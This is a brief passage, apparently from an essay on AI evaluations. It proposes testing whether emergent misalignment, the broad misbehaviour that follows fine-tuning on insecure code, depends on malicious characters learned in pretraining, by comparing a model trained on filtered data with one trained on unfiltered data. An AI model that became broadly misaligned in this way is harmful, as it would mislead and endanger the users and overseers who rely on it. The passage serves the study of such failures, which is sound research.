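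They also mostly concern abilities, which a program or an answer key can score. To calibrate the tests for a tendency such as emergent misalignment, researchers would need base models that differ only in that tendency. One way to build them would be to pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove malicious characters. Researchers could then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If only the first became broadly misaligned, that would be strong evidence that the misconduct depends on characters learned in pretraining. The filter would be much harder to build than the one for biology, because malicious characters appear throughout fiction, news and history, and a blocklist of technical terms wouldn't catch them.
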